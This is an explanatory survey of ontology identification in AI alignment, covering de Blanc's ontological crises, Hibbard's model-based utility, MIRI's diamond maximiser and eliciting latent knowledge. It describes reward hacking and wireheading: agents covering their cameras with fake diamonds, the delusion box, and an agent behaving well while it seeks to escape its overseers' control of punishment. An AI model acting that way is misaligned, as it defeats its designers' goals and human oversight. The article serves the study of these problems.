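# From Ontological Crises to Eliciting Latent Knowledge: How to Find Human Concepts in a Machine's World Model

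## Goals, world models and why the two can come apart

In AI alignment, the study of how to get AI systems to pursue what their designers intend, *ontology identification* is the problem of finding, within the model a system uses to predict the world, the things its goal refers to. The usual example is a machine whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms, added up over time. The machine also needs a model to predict what will happen if it heats a furnace or moves an arm. That model may contain nothing labeled "carbon" or "atom", only a few billion numbers that together predict the next camera image extremely well. In that case, nobody can calculate how much diamond a given plan would produce, even though the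 definition and the predictions are both good.

*Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) uses diamond as its example to avoid philosophical complications. The goals people actually have concern things like money or flourishing humans, which are much harder to define than a crystal. The same gap is also a problem when people give the machine no goal and only want a truthful answer to a question, such as whether a diamond is still in its vault. Researchers call that version of the problem eliciting latent knowledge.

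A few terms recur throughout. An agent is any person or thing that acts in order to achieve a goal; the definition comes from de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. A utility function is the goal in numerical form, a rule that gives each way things could turn out a number, higher for better. An agent that can't be sure what an action will lead to multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results, and takes the action with the highest total. In symbols, it picks the action $a$ that maximises the expected utility

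$$\sum_s P(s \mid a)\,U(s),$$

where $s$ runs over the possible states of the world.

The probabilities $P$ come from the agent's world model, which here means whatever it uses internally to work out what will happen. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) finds the term applied to everything from video generators to learned simulators, and settles on a similarly broad definition. A model's ontology is the set of things, states and relations it uses to describe the world. A street map's ontology includes roads and junctions but not trees. The LessWrong article *ontology identification* imagines a very convenient ontology for the diamond machine, in which the integer 6 marks every carbon atom and a list of the atom's bonds follows it. Counting diamond would then take about one line of code.

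The formula depends on the unstated assumption that $P$ and $U$ share an ontology. $U$ takes a state as input, so the world model has to supply that state in a form $U$ can use. If $U$ counts carbon atoms and the model supplies a few billion unlabelled numbers, the sum is undefined.

### Why not just reward the right pictures?

Most reinforcement learning avoids this problem by defining the goal in terms of what the agent observes, rather than the state of the world. In the standard picture, which Zhu lays out, the world is in some state at each moment, the agent takes an action, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the previous state and the action. The agent receives only an observation, such as a camera image, which may reveal only part of the state. Designers might score that image, or send the agent a reward, a number that arrives with each observation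 and whose total the agent tries to maximize.

Defining an agent's goal in terms of its observations is attractive because the designers built the sensors and so know the format of the observations. As de Blanc points out, the set of possible observation sequences stays the same however much the agent revises its ideas about physics, so the goal never loses its meaning.

But this is the wrong goal. Soares describes an agent that receives a video stream and earns reward only while smiling faces appear in it. A capable agent would put a photograph of smiling faces in front of the camera and keep it there. The agent would be working as specified, because this is the easiest way to earn the reward its designers defined.

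*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with diamonds. An agent moves around a grid pushing rocks and diamonds, sees only four squares at a time, and earns reward for the diamonds it sees in a goal area. Two special squares let it tape a picture of a diamond or a rock to its own camera lens. The agent gets the highest possible reward by covering its whole view with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area.

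How sure does an agent have to be that such a trick exists before it becomes worth using? Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, work this out for a "delusion box", meaning any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its own inputs. Let rewards run from 0 to 1, let $p$ be the probability the agent assigns to the box being real, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it would get in a world with a box if it left the box alone. Using the box yields at least $p$, since a working box can show a reward of 1 for ever. Ignoring it yields at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$, even on the generous assumption that honest work earns full marks in every world without a box. The first quantity exceeds the second once

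$$p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

The threshold is two thirds for an agent that averages 0.5 and about 91% for one that already averages 0.9. An agent with good evidence about its own wiring could be confident enough to reach even the higher threshold. Ring and Orseau argue that agents whose goal is to reach a certain observation, or to predict their observations correctly, would also use the box. Of their four types, only the agent that seeks knowledge of its environment would not, because it learns nothing from a box that shows it what it asked for.

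This behaviour is commonly called wireheading, after experiments in which rats with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres stimulated themselves compulsively and neglected food. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes it from the wider category of reward hacking, which includes any exploitation of a loophole in the reward function. A game-playing program that finds a bug worth a million points is hacking its reward, and a better scoring rule would fix that. Wireheading interferes with the measurement, so a better scoring rule would still receive the same false data.

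Soares argues that punishing the agent for touching the camera works only as long as people notice and still control the punishment. A sufficiently capable agent would behave well while it looked for a way to change that. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) adds that when people send a high reward because something good happened, the agent can't tell from the data whether the good event satisfied them or sending the reward did, and no observation can refute the second explanation.

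Everitt and colleagues offer some qualifications. If the agent also needs the camera to navigate, blinding it makes navigation harder. And if some fixed sequence of actions reliably does the job, there is always an observation-based reward rule that works, which is to reward only that exact sequence of actions and observations. On their grid, the sequence would be "one step up, one step right, stop". But a designer who could write that rule could have programmed the steps directly.

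Their more useful suggestion, which they take from Bill Hibbard, is to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world. An agent that has taped a fake diamond to its lens still needs an accurate internal record of where the real diamonds are, if only to predict what it would see with the tape off. A reward based on that record would give it no incentive to use the fake. But someone has to be able to read the record, which brings back the problem of the unlabelled numbers. In Everitt and colleagues' small example, one model stores 90% confidence in state 1 over state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), and another stores the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first model would push an agent with the second in the opposite direction.

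### A world model made of every possible program

The numbers are harder to read in some kinds of model than in others. Much of the early theory concerns agents that exist only as mathematical definitions. The best known of these agents build on Solomonoff induction, a method Ray Solomonoff published in 1964 for predicting any sequence of bits.

The method starts from a hypothesis space, the full set of world models under consideration. This set contains every computer program that outputs bits (strictly, every Turing machine, the standard mathematical idealisation of a computer). Each program receives a starting weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is its length in bits. Each extra bit of length halves the weight, which formalises Occam's razor by favouring shorter programs. When a bit arrives from the world, the method deletes every program that would have output something else. To predict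 the next bit, it compares the total weight of the remaining programs that output 0 next with the total weight of those that output 1.

Say the bits so far are 010101, and pretend that only two programs fit them. One is 10 bits long and repeats "01" forever. The other is 13 bits long and prints "010101" followed by endless ones. The first has $2^3 = 8$ times the weight of the second, so the method predicts 0 with probability 8/9. If the next bit is 1 instead, the first program is ruled out and the second gets all the weight.

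AIXI, which Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, turns this predictor into an agent. Its programs take the agent's actions as input and return observations and rewards. At each step, AIXI considers every possible sequence of actions up to some time horizon and computes the expected reward of each across all surviving programs. It then takes the first action of the best sequence, deletes the programs that predicted the result wrongly, and starts again. No real computer could run AIXI, because there are infinitely many programs and some of them never finish. It is nevertheless optimal in a sense that Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI*. No other agent earns a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with simpler ones counting for more, though another agent may well do better in a particular environment.

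Nobody can build AIXI, but it is a useful example because it has unlimited computing power. If nobody can write down the goal "make diamond" even for AIXI, then faster hardware won't solve the problem. AIXI as defined has a goal about its observations, namely the reward channel. The demonstration program *AIXIjs* (2017) puts a reinforcement learner of this family on a grid where one tile rewires its sensors to report the largest reward the software can represent, about $10^{16}$, so the rational choice for the agent is to go to that tile.

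*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) replaces AIXI's reward with a much wider class of utility functions, but these still assign values to histories of actions and observations. The value of a utility function that counted diamond would have to depend on what happens inside the programs, and AIXI only requires that a program's output bits match the agent's observations. Working out how to define such a function is the full diamond problem, which researchers worked on from 2014 to 2016.

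### A world model that comes out of training

In practice, people build world models by training a neural network, a large mathematical function made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results along with a constant, and passes the total through a simple fixed function (for instance, one that turns negative numbers into zero). The weights and constants are the network's parameters, which stay fixed after training. The numbers the units compute for a particular input are called activations, and they change with every input. To find out what a network has computed about a particular scene, researchers usually look at its activations.

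Training sets the parameters automatically, starting from random values and using gradient descent. At each step, the algorithm measures how wrong the output is with a single number, the loss. It then calculates whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, and nudges each one in the direction that lowers it. For example, suppose a network has one parameter, $w$, and outputs $w$ times its input. The input is 2, the right answer is 6, and $w$ starts at 1, so the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope of the error with respect to $w$ is −16, so subtracting 0.05 times the slope raises $w$ to 1.8, which raises the output to 3.6 and lowers the error to 5.76. After more steps like this, $w$ settles at 3. Real training does the same with billions of parameters and enormous numbers of examples.

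Generalisation is what the network does with inputs outside its training data, and the loss on the training data doesn't determine it. "Multiply by 3" and "add 4" both fit the example above perfectly, but at an input of 10 they give 30 and 14. The rule a trained network learns depends on its design and the quirks of gradient descent as well as on the data, and in a large network it is often hard to tell which rule it has learned.

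To get a world model this way, one trains a network, called a predictor, to forecast observations. The training procedure doesn't specify any objects, but a predictor can lower its loss by keeping track of them. In a talk that Gerlach announced as *Eliciting latent knowledge*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives the example of a video model that infers the positions and velocities of objects in order to predict the next frame. These are latent variables, which a model infers instead of observing directly. Some designs include latent variables explicitly. Zhu distinguishes models that predict future observations directly from models that first compress past observations into an internal state and then predict how that state will evolve. Language models, which learn to predict the next word or word fragment, may pick up an implicit world model from the descriptions of events and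 consequences in their training text.

Some theory suggests that this is more or less unavoidable. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that performs well enough across a varied set of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, and that one can recover this model by examining how the agent acts when given different goals. The original proof covers environments that the agent observes fully. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that see only part of the state, and to less general agents. These results show that a world model exists, but the original framework starts with a given list of states. The recovered model therefore consists of predictions about states that already have names, which leaves open how the network represents those states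 internally.

The two kinds of world model are partly related. Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a huge network to predict internet-scale data may be viewed as a rough but feasible approximation to Solomonoff's universal prediction. The resemblance is in the quality of the predictions. A theorist writes down AIXI's hypothesis space and can ask what would happen if it contained different things, whereas people studying a network have to work with the particular parameters that gradient descent produced.

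### A world model that a person can read

A Bayes net is an example of a world model whose workings are all visible. It is a diagram of nodes and arrows. Each node is a quantity that can take different values, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. Each node also has a table that gives the probabilities of its values for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it.

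In this example, a room has a diamond in it and a camera on the wall. The net has three nodes: whether there is a robbery, whether someone tampers with the camera, and whether the image shows a diamond. Arrows run from robbery to tampering, and from both to the image. The probability of a robbery is 10%, robbers tamper with the camera half the time, and nobody else ever does. The image shows a diamond if the diamond is there or if someone has tampered with the camera.

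Inference means fixing the nodes one has seen and computing the probabilities of the rest. Before anyone looks, the probability that the image will show a diamond is 95%, with 90% coming from no robbery and 5% from a robbery with tampering. Once the image does show a diamond, the probability of robbery falls from 10% to 5/95, or about 5%, so the image is reassuring, but less than it seems. If someone then learns that the camera was tampered with, the probability of robbery rises to 100%, although the image hasn't changed.

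Now suppose an agent can either leave things as they are or tape a photograph of the diamond over the lens and send the guard home. The second plan guarantees that the image shows a diamond, but it raises the chance of robbery to 50%. Two agents can share the same world model, predict these outcomes correctly, and still choose differently because their goals differ. An agent whose utility is 1 when the image shows a diamond chooses the photograph, since that raises the chance of such an image from 95% to 100%. An agent whose utility is 1 when no robbery takes place leaves the camera alone, since the photograph plan would lower the chance of avoiding a robbery from 90% to 50%.

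In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) use Bayes nets as a simplified model of a trained predictor, while acknowledging that any real network will reason in messier ways. This simplification made the second agent's utility function easy to write, because the net has a node labelled "robbery". In a trained network, someone would first have to find the equivalent of that node, which might be a pattern spread over thousands of activations or might not clearly exist.

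## 2011 to 2013: the ontological crisis and a first method of translation

Programmers can write a utility function by hand only for an ontology they understand, which usually means one they designed. But an agent that can never change its ontology won't be very powerful. So in 2011 de Blanc considered an agent that starts with a model its programmers understand and later replaces it with a better one. The agent's original goal may then have no clear meaning, and the agent can't plan until the goal has a clear meaning again. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) credits him as the first to define the problem.

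His example is an agent that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move, and the agent's model tracks atoms, so the goal is easy to state. Then someone replaces the model with a quantum one. Atoms are not clearly defined objects in quantum physics, and the new model may not include them at all. The agent's predictions get better, but it can no longer work out the utility of anything.

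A goal about observations would still apply after the agent changed its model, but de Blanc rejected that option because designers care about what the agent does to its surroundings, and a reward signal is only a proxy for that. He wanted the utility function to refer to the world directly, so he needed a way to translate it from one model to the next.

### Translating a goal between two models

The method applies to finite state models. As in standard reinforcement learning, these models have actions, observations and hidden states, but the number of states is finite and each observation depends only on the current state.

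Two kinds of matrix describe the model completely. Each action $x$ has a transition matrix $T^x$ (the $x$ is a label, not an exponent), whose entries are the probabilities of moving from the column's state to the row's state. The output matrix $A$ has a column for each state and a row for each possible observation. With $n$ states, $m$ actions and $s$ observations, there are $m$ transition matrices of size $n \times n$ and one output matrix of size $s \times n$.

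Call the old model $O_0$ and the new one $O_1$. The utility function $U$ assigns a number to each state of $O_0$. De Blanc looks for a function $\phi$ that takes each new state back to the old state it corresponds to, so that the agent can look up the utility there. Since the match may be inexact, $\phi$ gives a probability for each old state, and the utility of a new state $j$ is the average

$$U_1(j) = \sum_i \phi_{ij}\,U(i).$$

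He sets three requirements for $\phi$. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labelled. If the models are isomorphic (identical apart from labels), $\phi$ should pair each state with its counterpart. If they are nearly isomorphic, $\phi$ should nearly do so. The last requirement matters most in practice, and he defends it by arguing that both models describe the same reality and so should resemble each other. This is plausible for two maps of a building, but less so for classical and quantum physics.

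To measure how close $\phi$ comes to this ideal, he borrows the idea of bisimulation from computer science, in which each model should be able to simulate the other. This requires a second function from old states to new ones, which he writes $\phi^{-1}$, although it may not be a true inverse. The result of an action in the new model can then be predicted by translating the current state into the old model with $\phi$, applying the action there, and translating the result back with $\phi^{-1}$. This prediction, $\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi$, should be close to the new model's direct prediction, $T_1^x$. The same should hold in the other direction. The two models should also give similar predictions of what the agent will see, so $A_0\phi$ should be close to $A_1$, and $A_1\phi^{-1}$ to $A_0$.

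"Close" here means a small Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a true distribution $P$ and an approximation $Q$, this is

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{Q_i}.$$

It is zero when the two distributions are the same, and infinite if $Q$ gives zero probability to something that can happen. For matrices, one adds up the divergences of the columns. The method then chooses $\phi$ and $\phi^{-1}$ to minimise

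$$\sum_x \Big[ D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi) + D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x\phi^{-1}) \Big] + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\phi^{-1}).$$

(The formula printed in the paper has an extra factor in each of the last two terms, which makes the sizes of the matrices disagree. The version here follows the paper's prose.)

### Four cells become five

The one worked example is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four cells. The agent can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it tries to move past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so the utilities of the four cells are 0, 0, 0 and 1. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

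De Blanc searched for $\phi$ by hill climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making small changes that improve the score. The search can get stuck at a solution that no small change improves, and it found several such solutions. The best of ten runs gave the two translations below. An entry without a percentage is a near-certain match.

| New cell | Old cell it becomes under $\phi$ |
|---|---|
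| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 (middle) | 2 (50.3%) or 3 (49.6%) |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

| Old cell | New cell it becomes under $\phi^{-1}$ |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 (71.5%), 3 (27.0%) or 1 (1.4%) |
| 3 | 4 (71.5%), 3 (28.3%) or 1 (0.1%) |
| 4 (right end) | 5 |

$\phi$ maps the end cells to the end cells and their neighbours to their neighbours, and it treats the new middle cell as about half old cell 2 and half old cell 3. The translated utilities are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the agent goes to the rightmost cell, as almost anyone would want. He thought one could also, at a stretch, defend stopping one cell short, since the corridor is longer than the agent expected. The method also handles a graded goal sensibly. If the old utilities had been 0, 1, 2 and 3, the new ones would be 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3.

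The two models can't simulate each other perfectly, because walking from one end to the other takes three moves in one and four in the other. Suppose the agent is in new cell 4 and moves left, which takes it to new cell 3. In the simulation, $\phi$ turns new cell 4 into old cell 3, the move leads to old cell 2, and $\phi^{-1}$ turns that into new cell 3 with a probability of only 27%. The probability isn't zero because the simulation would then rule out a move that really happens, and the divergence would be infinite.

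De Blanc noted that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true for the ends, but the new middle cell maps back to itself only 28% of the time, and otherwise nearly always to one of its neighbours. This error is harmless when only the right end matters, but it wouldn't be if the goal were to stand in the exact middle.

### What the method can't translate

The paper acknowledges that the method is ad hoc, works only for one class of models, and takes too much computation for large ones. It leaves open how to handle continuous models, time steps of different sizes, and new sensors or motors. It also doesn't apply the method to the physics example that motivated it. jimrandomh (2011) shared the paper on the forum LessWrong in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*. One commenter there thought the search for specific algorithms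 was premature because so many philosophical problems were still open. Another asked why the method used Kullback-Leibler divergence, which changes when the two distributions are swapped. The paper doesn't justify that choice, which affects the answer, as the 27% in the corridor example shows.

The method also has a limitation that better algorithms wouldn't fix. It matches states by how they respond to actions and what the agent observes in them, without using $U$. Suppose the old model has one state with a real diamond and another with a perfect fake, and the two behave identically in every other respect. Swapping them in $\phi$ and $\phi^{-1}$ doesn't change the score, so the method may well translate "real" as "fake". Christiano and colleagues later built their problem around a similar difficulty, in which the cameras show the same pleasant scene whatever is really happening.

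The method also can't produce new values. Every translated utility is an average of old ones, so nothing in the new model can be better than the best thing in the old model. *What's a good ontology?* (2015) points out that people do acquire new values when their model of the world changes, and gives the example of someone who learns that there are other planets and comes to care about space exploration, which they couldn't have wanted before. Many designers would prefer that an artificial agent didn't acquire new values this way.

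### How people keep their values when physics changes

De Blanc suggested finding out how humans reinterpret their values in a new ontology. *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (Dai, 2012) took up the question with the story of a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. The robot's model of the world contains everyday objects, school-level physics and a little psychology for people and pets. A prankster upgrades the model to modern particle physics. The robot then crashes, because its utility function takes a list of objects with shapes and colours as input and the new model doesn't provide one.

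A crash is easy to notice, but LessWrong's reference article *Ontological Crisis* raises the possibility that the agent's goals could change undetected until something goes wrong.

Dai thinks that human values have the same form as the robot's. In their everyday models, people divide the world into themselves, other people and "dumb matter". They represent pain as a sort of tag attached to a person, although physics contains no such tag. Being selfish is easy with such a model because it only requires treating the object labelled "self" differently from the rest. An AI whose model contained only particles would need a detailed description of itself before it could be selfish.

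Yet people learn physics and continue to function. Dai's explanation is that they keep their old ontology and values, and add some rules for consulting physics when it would improve a prediction. An engineer can use quantum mechanics without deciding which movements of particles amount to pain. Dai doubts that this approach would still work in a future where a mind might have a vast number of copies or merge with others into a group with no clear boundaries.

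One commenter on the post proposed a general solution. Human perception turns the physical world into everyday objects, and human values turn those objects into a judgement, so applying perception and then values gives a function from physics to value. This is de Blanc's composition of $U$ with $\phi$, where $\phi$ is perception. But perception makes mistakes, so the function would count a good enough waxwork as a person.

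The object of a goal may turn out not to exist. The usual human example of an ontological crisis is a believer's loss of faith in God. Dai considers this crisis mild at most, because the rest of the believer's ontology stays the same. Another commenter replied that a missing object is a much harder problem than an object made of smaller parts. Pärnpuu gives the example of a system whose goal is to find the sister of someone who has no sister. De Blanc's method cannot signal that the sister doesn't exist. If every state of the old model includes a sister, then so does the translation of every new state, because the probabilities that $\phi$ gives for a new state must add up to 1.

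Dai also takes seriously the possibility that no principled translation of human values exists, since evolution put human world models together piecemeal. A commenter suspected instead that far too many translations would fit. The corridor example gives the commenter some support, because two different answers are defensible even there.

### An agent that never abandons its ontology

An early objection to de Blanc's set-up is that some agents would never have an ontological crisis. Programmers might write an agent's utility function and its prior, the probabilities it starts with, in the same ontology. Evidence can then change the probabilities of the hypotheses in the prior, but it can't add a hypothesis stated in a different ontology. If none of the hypotheses fits what the agent sees, the agent becomes more and more confused. If the hypotheses are flexible enough, the agent models the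 new evidence in the original ontology. In both cases, the utility function still applies as before.

For example, suppose the corridor agent can only believe in four cells, but can also believe that its motor is faulty. After finding that the crossing takes four moves, it might conclude that cell 3 has a hidden catch that uses up one move. This theory fits every observation that a five-cell corridor could produce. The false belief does no harm, because the agent still wants to reach the right end and still gets there.

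A false belief could do serious harm if the goal concerned something in the middle of the corridor. The utility function would still apply to the agent's model, but the things in the model might no longer correspond to what the designers meant. Later work on diamond-making agents found a worse case, in which the agent can believe only in classical atoms.

The objection is correct about agents of this kind, but de Blanc's practical proposal comes close to describing one. He expected a real agent to divide its belief among many ontologies. The programmer would write the utility function for one ontology, and a procedure would translate it into the others before anyone turned the agent on. Such an agent never leaves its original set of models either. He also considered using a single large model, giving utilities to only some of its states and having the agent generalise to the rest. The translation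 problem remains, but the designers now have to solve it before they know which model is true.

### Goals that refer to a learned model

If designers can't write down the right model in advance, the agent has to learn one, and the goal has to refer to a model that doesn't exist yet. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed a way to do this as a remedy for the delusion box. The agent first spends a training period learning about its environment. From its history $h$ of actions and observations, it picks the single most probable program $q_0$, balancing how well a program fits the history against how short it is. It then calculates utility from the program's internal states:

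$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q_0)\; u_{q_0}(h, z),$$

where $z$ runs over the possible histories of those states. In words, the agent scores each version of what may have happened in the world and weights it by its probability.

One of his two examples contains a variable that is either true or false. It holds its value for four steps and then takes a random one. The agent gets 1 point whenever its action at the previous step matches the variable's current value. It can predict three steps out of four and has to guess the other, so it averages

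$$\tfrac{3}{4}\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{4}\times\tfrac{1}{2} = 0.875.$$

The agent can also overwrite what it observes. If it keeps doing so, it loses track of the real variable and its average score falls to 0.5, so it does not overwrite its observations. If the goal were to match the observation rather than the real variable, overwriting would earn the maximum score every time.

Hibbard acknowledges that two examples don't prove that a broad class of agents would behave this way. The incentive to keep a clear view also depends on the world being somewhat unpredictable, because an agent that has learned an accurate model of a fully predictable world gains nothing from further observation.

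The harder part is connecting the goal to the learned model. In Hibbard's other example, the environment has three true-or-false variables, and the agent observes two of them. The goal refers to "the environment variable that is not observed", and exactly one variable in the learned model fits that description. If none or several fit, the goal would not identify a variable. For a goal such as keeping John Smith healthy, the designers would supply descriptions and pictures, and the agent would have to find the part of its model that matches them. If it finds no match, it either fails or keeps learning in case it finds one later. The match may also change as the model improves, which recreates the ontological crisis de Blanc described.

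Hibbard expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write specifications that work. He assumes that the utility function includes algorithms for matching these specifications to the model, but does not discuss how they would work. In his examples, a short phrase is enough to serve as a specification because the learned models consist of a few true-or-false variables with simple rules, and each variable in the environment has its own counterpart in the model.

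## 2014 to 2016: finding diamond inside an unbounded agent's hypotheses

Hibbard assumed that designers could match the description of a goal to the right part of a learned model. In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein listed that step as an open problem in their research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit where they worked. Given a goal stated in some ontology, they asked how to identify that ontology in a world model, and which types of world model allow this. The second question matters because designers have some say over the kind of model an agent uses. If some kinds are easier to read, designers could build agents that use only those.

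### Why the problem is part of stating the task

Soares and Fallenstein wanted researchers to be able to say exactly what problem an AI system should solve before anyone relied on one to solve it. They compared this to chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of all possible continuations. No computer can build the whole tree, but programmers can learn from the idea what a practical chess program has to approximate. In 1836, before there was such a theory, even a careful thinker like Edgar Allan Poe wrongly argued that no machine could play chess, because the position on the board never forces a particular move. Soares and Fallenstein accepted that in many fields the working machine came before the theory, but they wanted the theory first here because mistakes could kill people.

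For agents that act in the world, the nearest thing to Shannon's ideal player was AIXI, along with a score that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007. The score rates an agent $A$ by

$$\sum_M 2^{-\ell(M)}\,R_M(A),$$

where $M$ runs over the programs that could be the agent's environment, $\ell(M)$ is the program's length in bits, and $R_M(A)$ is the total reward that $A$ receives there. An agent that seizes control of its own reward channel does extremely well by this measure.

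To score an agent on how much diamond it makes, one would replace $R_M(A)$ with $D_M(A)$, the amount of diamond that exists in $M$ when $A$ acts in it. $R$ has an exact definition, because the rewards are part of the program's output. $D$ has none. All there is to work with is a program and a record of actions and observations, and nobody knows how to get a number of carbon atoms out of those. Without $D$, one can't even say which of two diamond-making agents is better. This is why Soares calls ontology identification the final step in formally specifying the problem that a real agent faces. (The formula also treats the agent as separate from its environment, although a real agent is part of the world it models. The agenda lists that as another open problem.)

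Soares thought it plausible that any detailed model of a world with diamonds would contain something that roughly corresponds to atoms, much as an atomic model contains something that corresponds to water. But the correspondence might be convoluted and full of edge cases, particularly if the model is based on quantum mechanics.

### The diamond maximiser

MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky turned the example into a challenge. *Diamond maximizer* (Yudkowsky, 2015) asks for a program that, on a large enough computer, would create about as much diamond as physics allows. A carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons, whatever the number of neutrons. The utility of a whole history of the universe is

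$$U = \sum_c \int \mathbf{1}[c \text{ is bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms}]\;d\tau,$$

where $c$ runs over all carbon atoms and $\tau$ is time as measured by a clock travelling with the atom. In words, it is the total time that carbon atoms spend as part of a diamond.

An earlier version of the page apparently had "three" where it now has "four", since one reader quoted it that way and asked whether the number should be four. Carbon atoms bonded to three others make graphite, so even the easy part, defining diamond, is harder to get right than it looks.

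If nobody can specify a diamond maximiser even with unlimited computing power, then the complexity of human values can't be the only thing that makes AI alignment hard. Yudkowsky also describes a simpler version of the problem, in which the rest of the world can affect the agent's computer only through its sensors, and the agent meets no others like itself. He thinks ontology identification is the main difficulty left in that version.

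Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article on a website that Yudkowsky set up to explain AI safety, describes attempts to build this simpler agent and explains where each one fails. It starts from AIXI-tl, a finite version of AIXI that considers only programs shorter than $l$ bits that run in less than time $t$. After a while, the surviving programs predict the agent's webcam images very well. One of them could contain a model of every atom in the world, but the designers wouldn't know where it was or what format it was in, and no general rule converts a program's working memory into a count of carbon atoms.

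Arbital's extreme case is a program that simulates a large universe, finds a superintelligent civilisation that has evolved there, and induces it to predict the webcam's next bits. A utility function that measures the amount of diamond would have to decode that universe, find the civilisation, decode its thoughts and locate its concept of diamond, if it has one. It would succeed only if the civilisation had already worked out how much diamond there is in the world outside the simulation.

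The companion tutorial, *ontology identification*, separates two things that designers might not know. The first is where carbon is in the agent's model. A programmer could hold graphite, carbon nanotubes and a diamond up to the webcam and watch which parts of the model respond, but would have to search again whenever the agent reorganised its model to save computing time. The second is what carbon really is, because the designers' physics could be wrong. The second case is easier to analyse formally, though it sounds more exotic.

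### An agent that believes only in atoms

If programmers in about 1900 knew about atoms but not about nuclei, they could rule out unreadable programs by allowing only one kind of hypothesis, a simulation of an entire universe of classical atoms in a format they designed. Counting diamond in that format is trivial. The tutorial allows up to $10^{100}$ particles over $10^{50}$ light years. Arbital calls an agent limited to these hypotheses AIXI-atomic.

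Classical physics didn't explain everything people had already observed. It implied, for instance, that a hot object should give off unlimited energy at short wavelengths, a failure known as the ultraviolet catastrophe. So the programmers first add whatever makeshift rules they need to match existing observations. To connect each universe to the agent's senses, they also supply a fixed rule that turns the simulated light falling on the simulated webcam into predicted webcam data.

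The agent then works much like AIXI, except that it counts the diamond in each possible future instead of adding up rewards. Pictures of diamonds don't add to that count, so the agent has no reason to tape one over its camera lens.

But then it observes the result of a quantum experiment. No simple universe of classical atoms would produce that result. A universe of classical atoms can still contain a computer that simulates quantum physics, so the simplest hypothesis left is probably that an enormous computer made of classical atoms is simulating a quantum universe and feeding the results to the webcam.

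This resembles the corridor agent that explained a fifth cell as a hidden catch in the fourth, but here the false belief ruins the goal. Under the new hypothesis, the diamonds that people can touch are patterns in the computer's memory. The utility function counts only diamond in the universe outside the computer, and that universe doesn't exist. The agent can still predict experiments correctly while it tries to fill an imaginary place with diamond. According to Arbital, it isn't obvious what this would look like to an observer.

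One might blame the narrow hypothesis space. The tutorial answers with an agent that can consider other kinds of physics, but whose utility function returns 0 for any universe in which it finds no fundamental carbon atoms (atoms that are basic objects of the model and have no parts). Let $C$ be the hypotheses with fundamental carbon and $Q$ all the others. The expected utility of an action $a$ is

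$$P(Q)\times 0 + P(C)\;E[D \mid C, a],$$

where $D$ is the amount of diamond that the utility function counts. Only the second term depends on the action, however small $P(C)$ becomes.

Suppose the agent is now almost certain of quantum physics and gives the giant atomic computer a one-in-a-million chance. Plan A turns a whole planet into diamond if quantum physics is true, but achieves nothing in the outer universe if there is one. Plan B wastes the planet but would add one unit of diamond to the outer universe. Plan A scores 0 and plan B scores one millionth, so the agent chooses B. It has the right beliefs about physics but acts on a possibility it considers very unlikely. Replacing the 0 for quantum worlds with any other constant wouldn't change the choice, because it would add the same amount to both plans. This illustrates Arbital's point that an agent that gives no probability to worlds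 made of quarks behaves exactly like one that is indifferent to what happens in them.

Programmers today know about quantum mechanics and could avoid this particular mistake. But physicists have known about quantum fields for less than a century, and Arbital argues that it would be rash to build an agent that fails if they discover something more fundamental. Arbital also argues that an agent is likely to find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovers that they are made of something unexpected, and that the new representation could be enough to break a hand-written utility function.

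### Rebinding the utility function

When the agent learns about nuclei, common sense suggests it should conclude that a carbon atom was a nucleus with six protons all along, and count those. Arbital calls the problem of producing this behaviour utility rebinding, and states that there weren't yet "any candidate formulas for utility rebinding, period". This is slightly overstated, because de Blanc's map does rebind a utility function between two small finite models, but no formula existed that could translate "carbon atom" into "nucleus with six protons".

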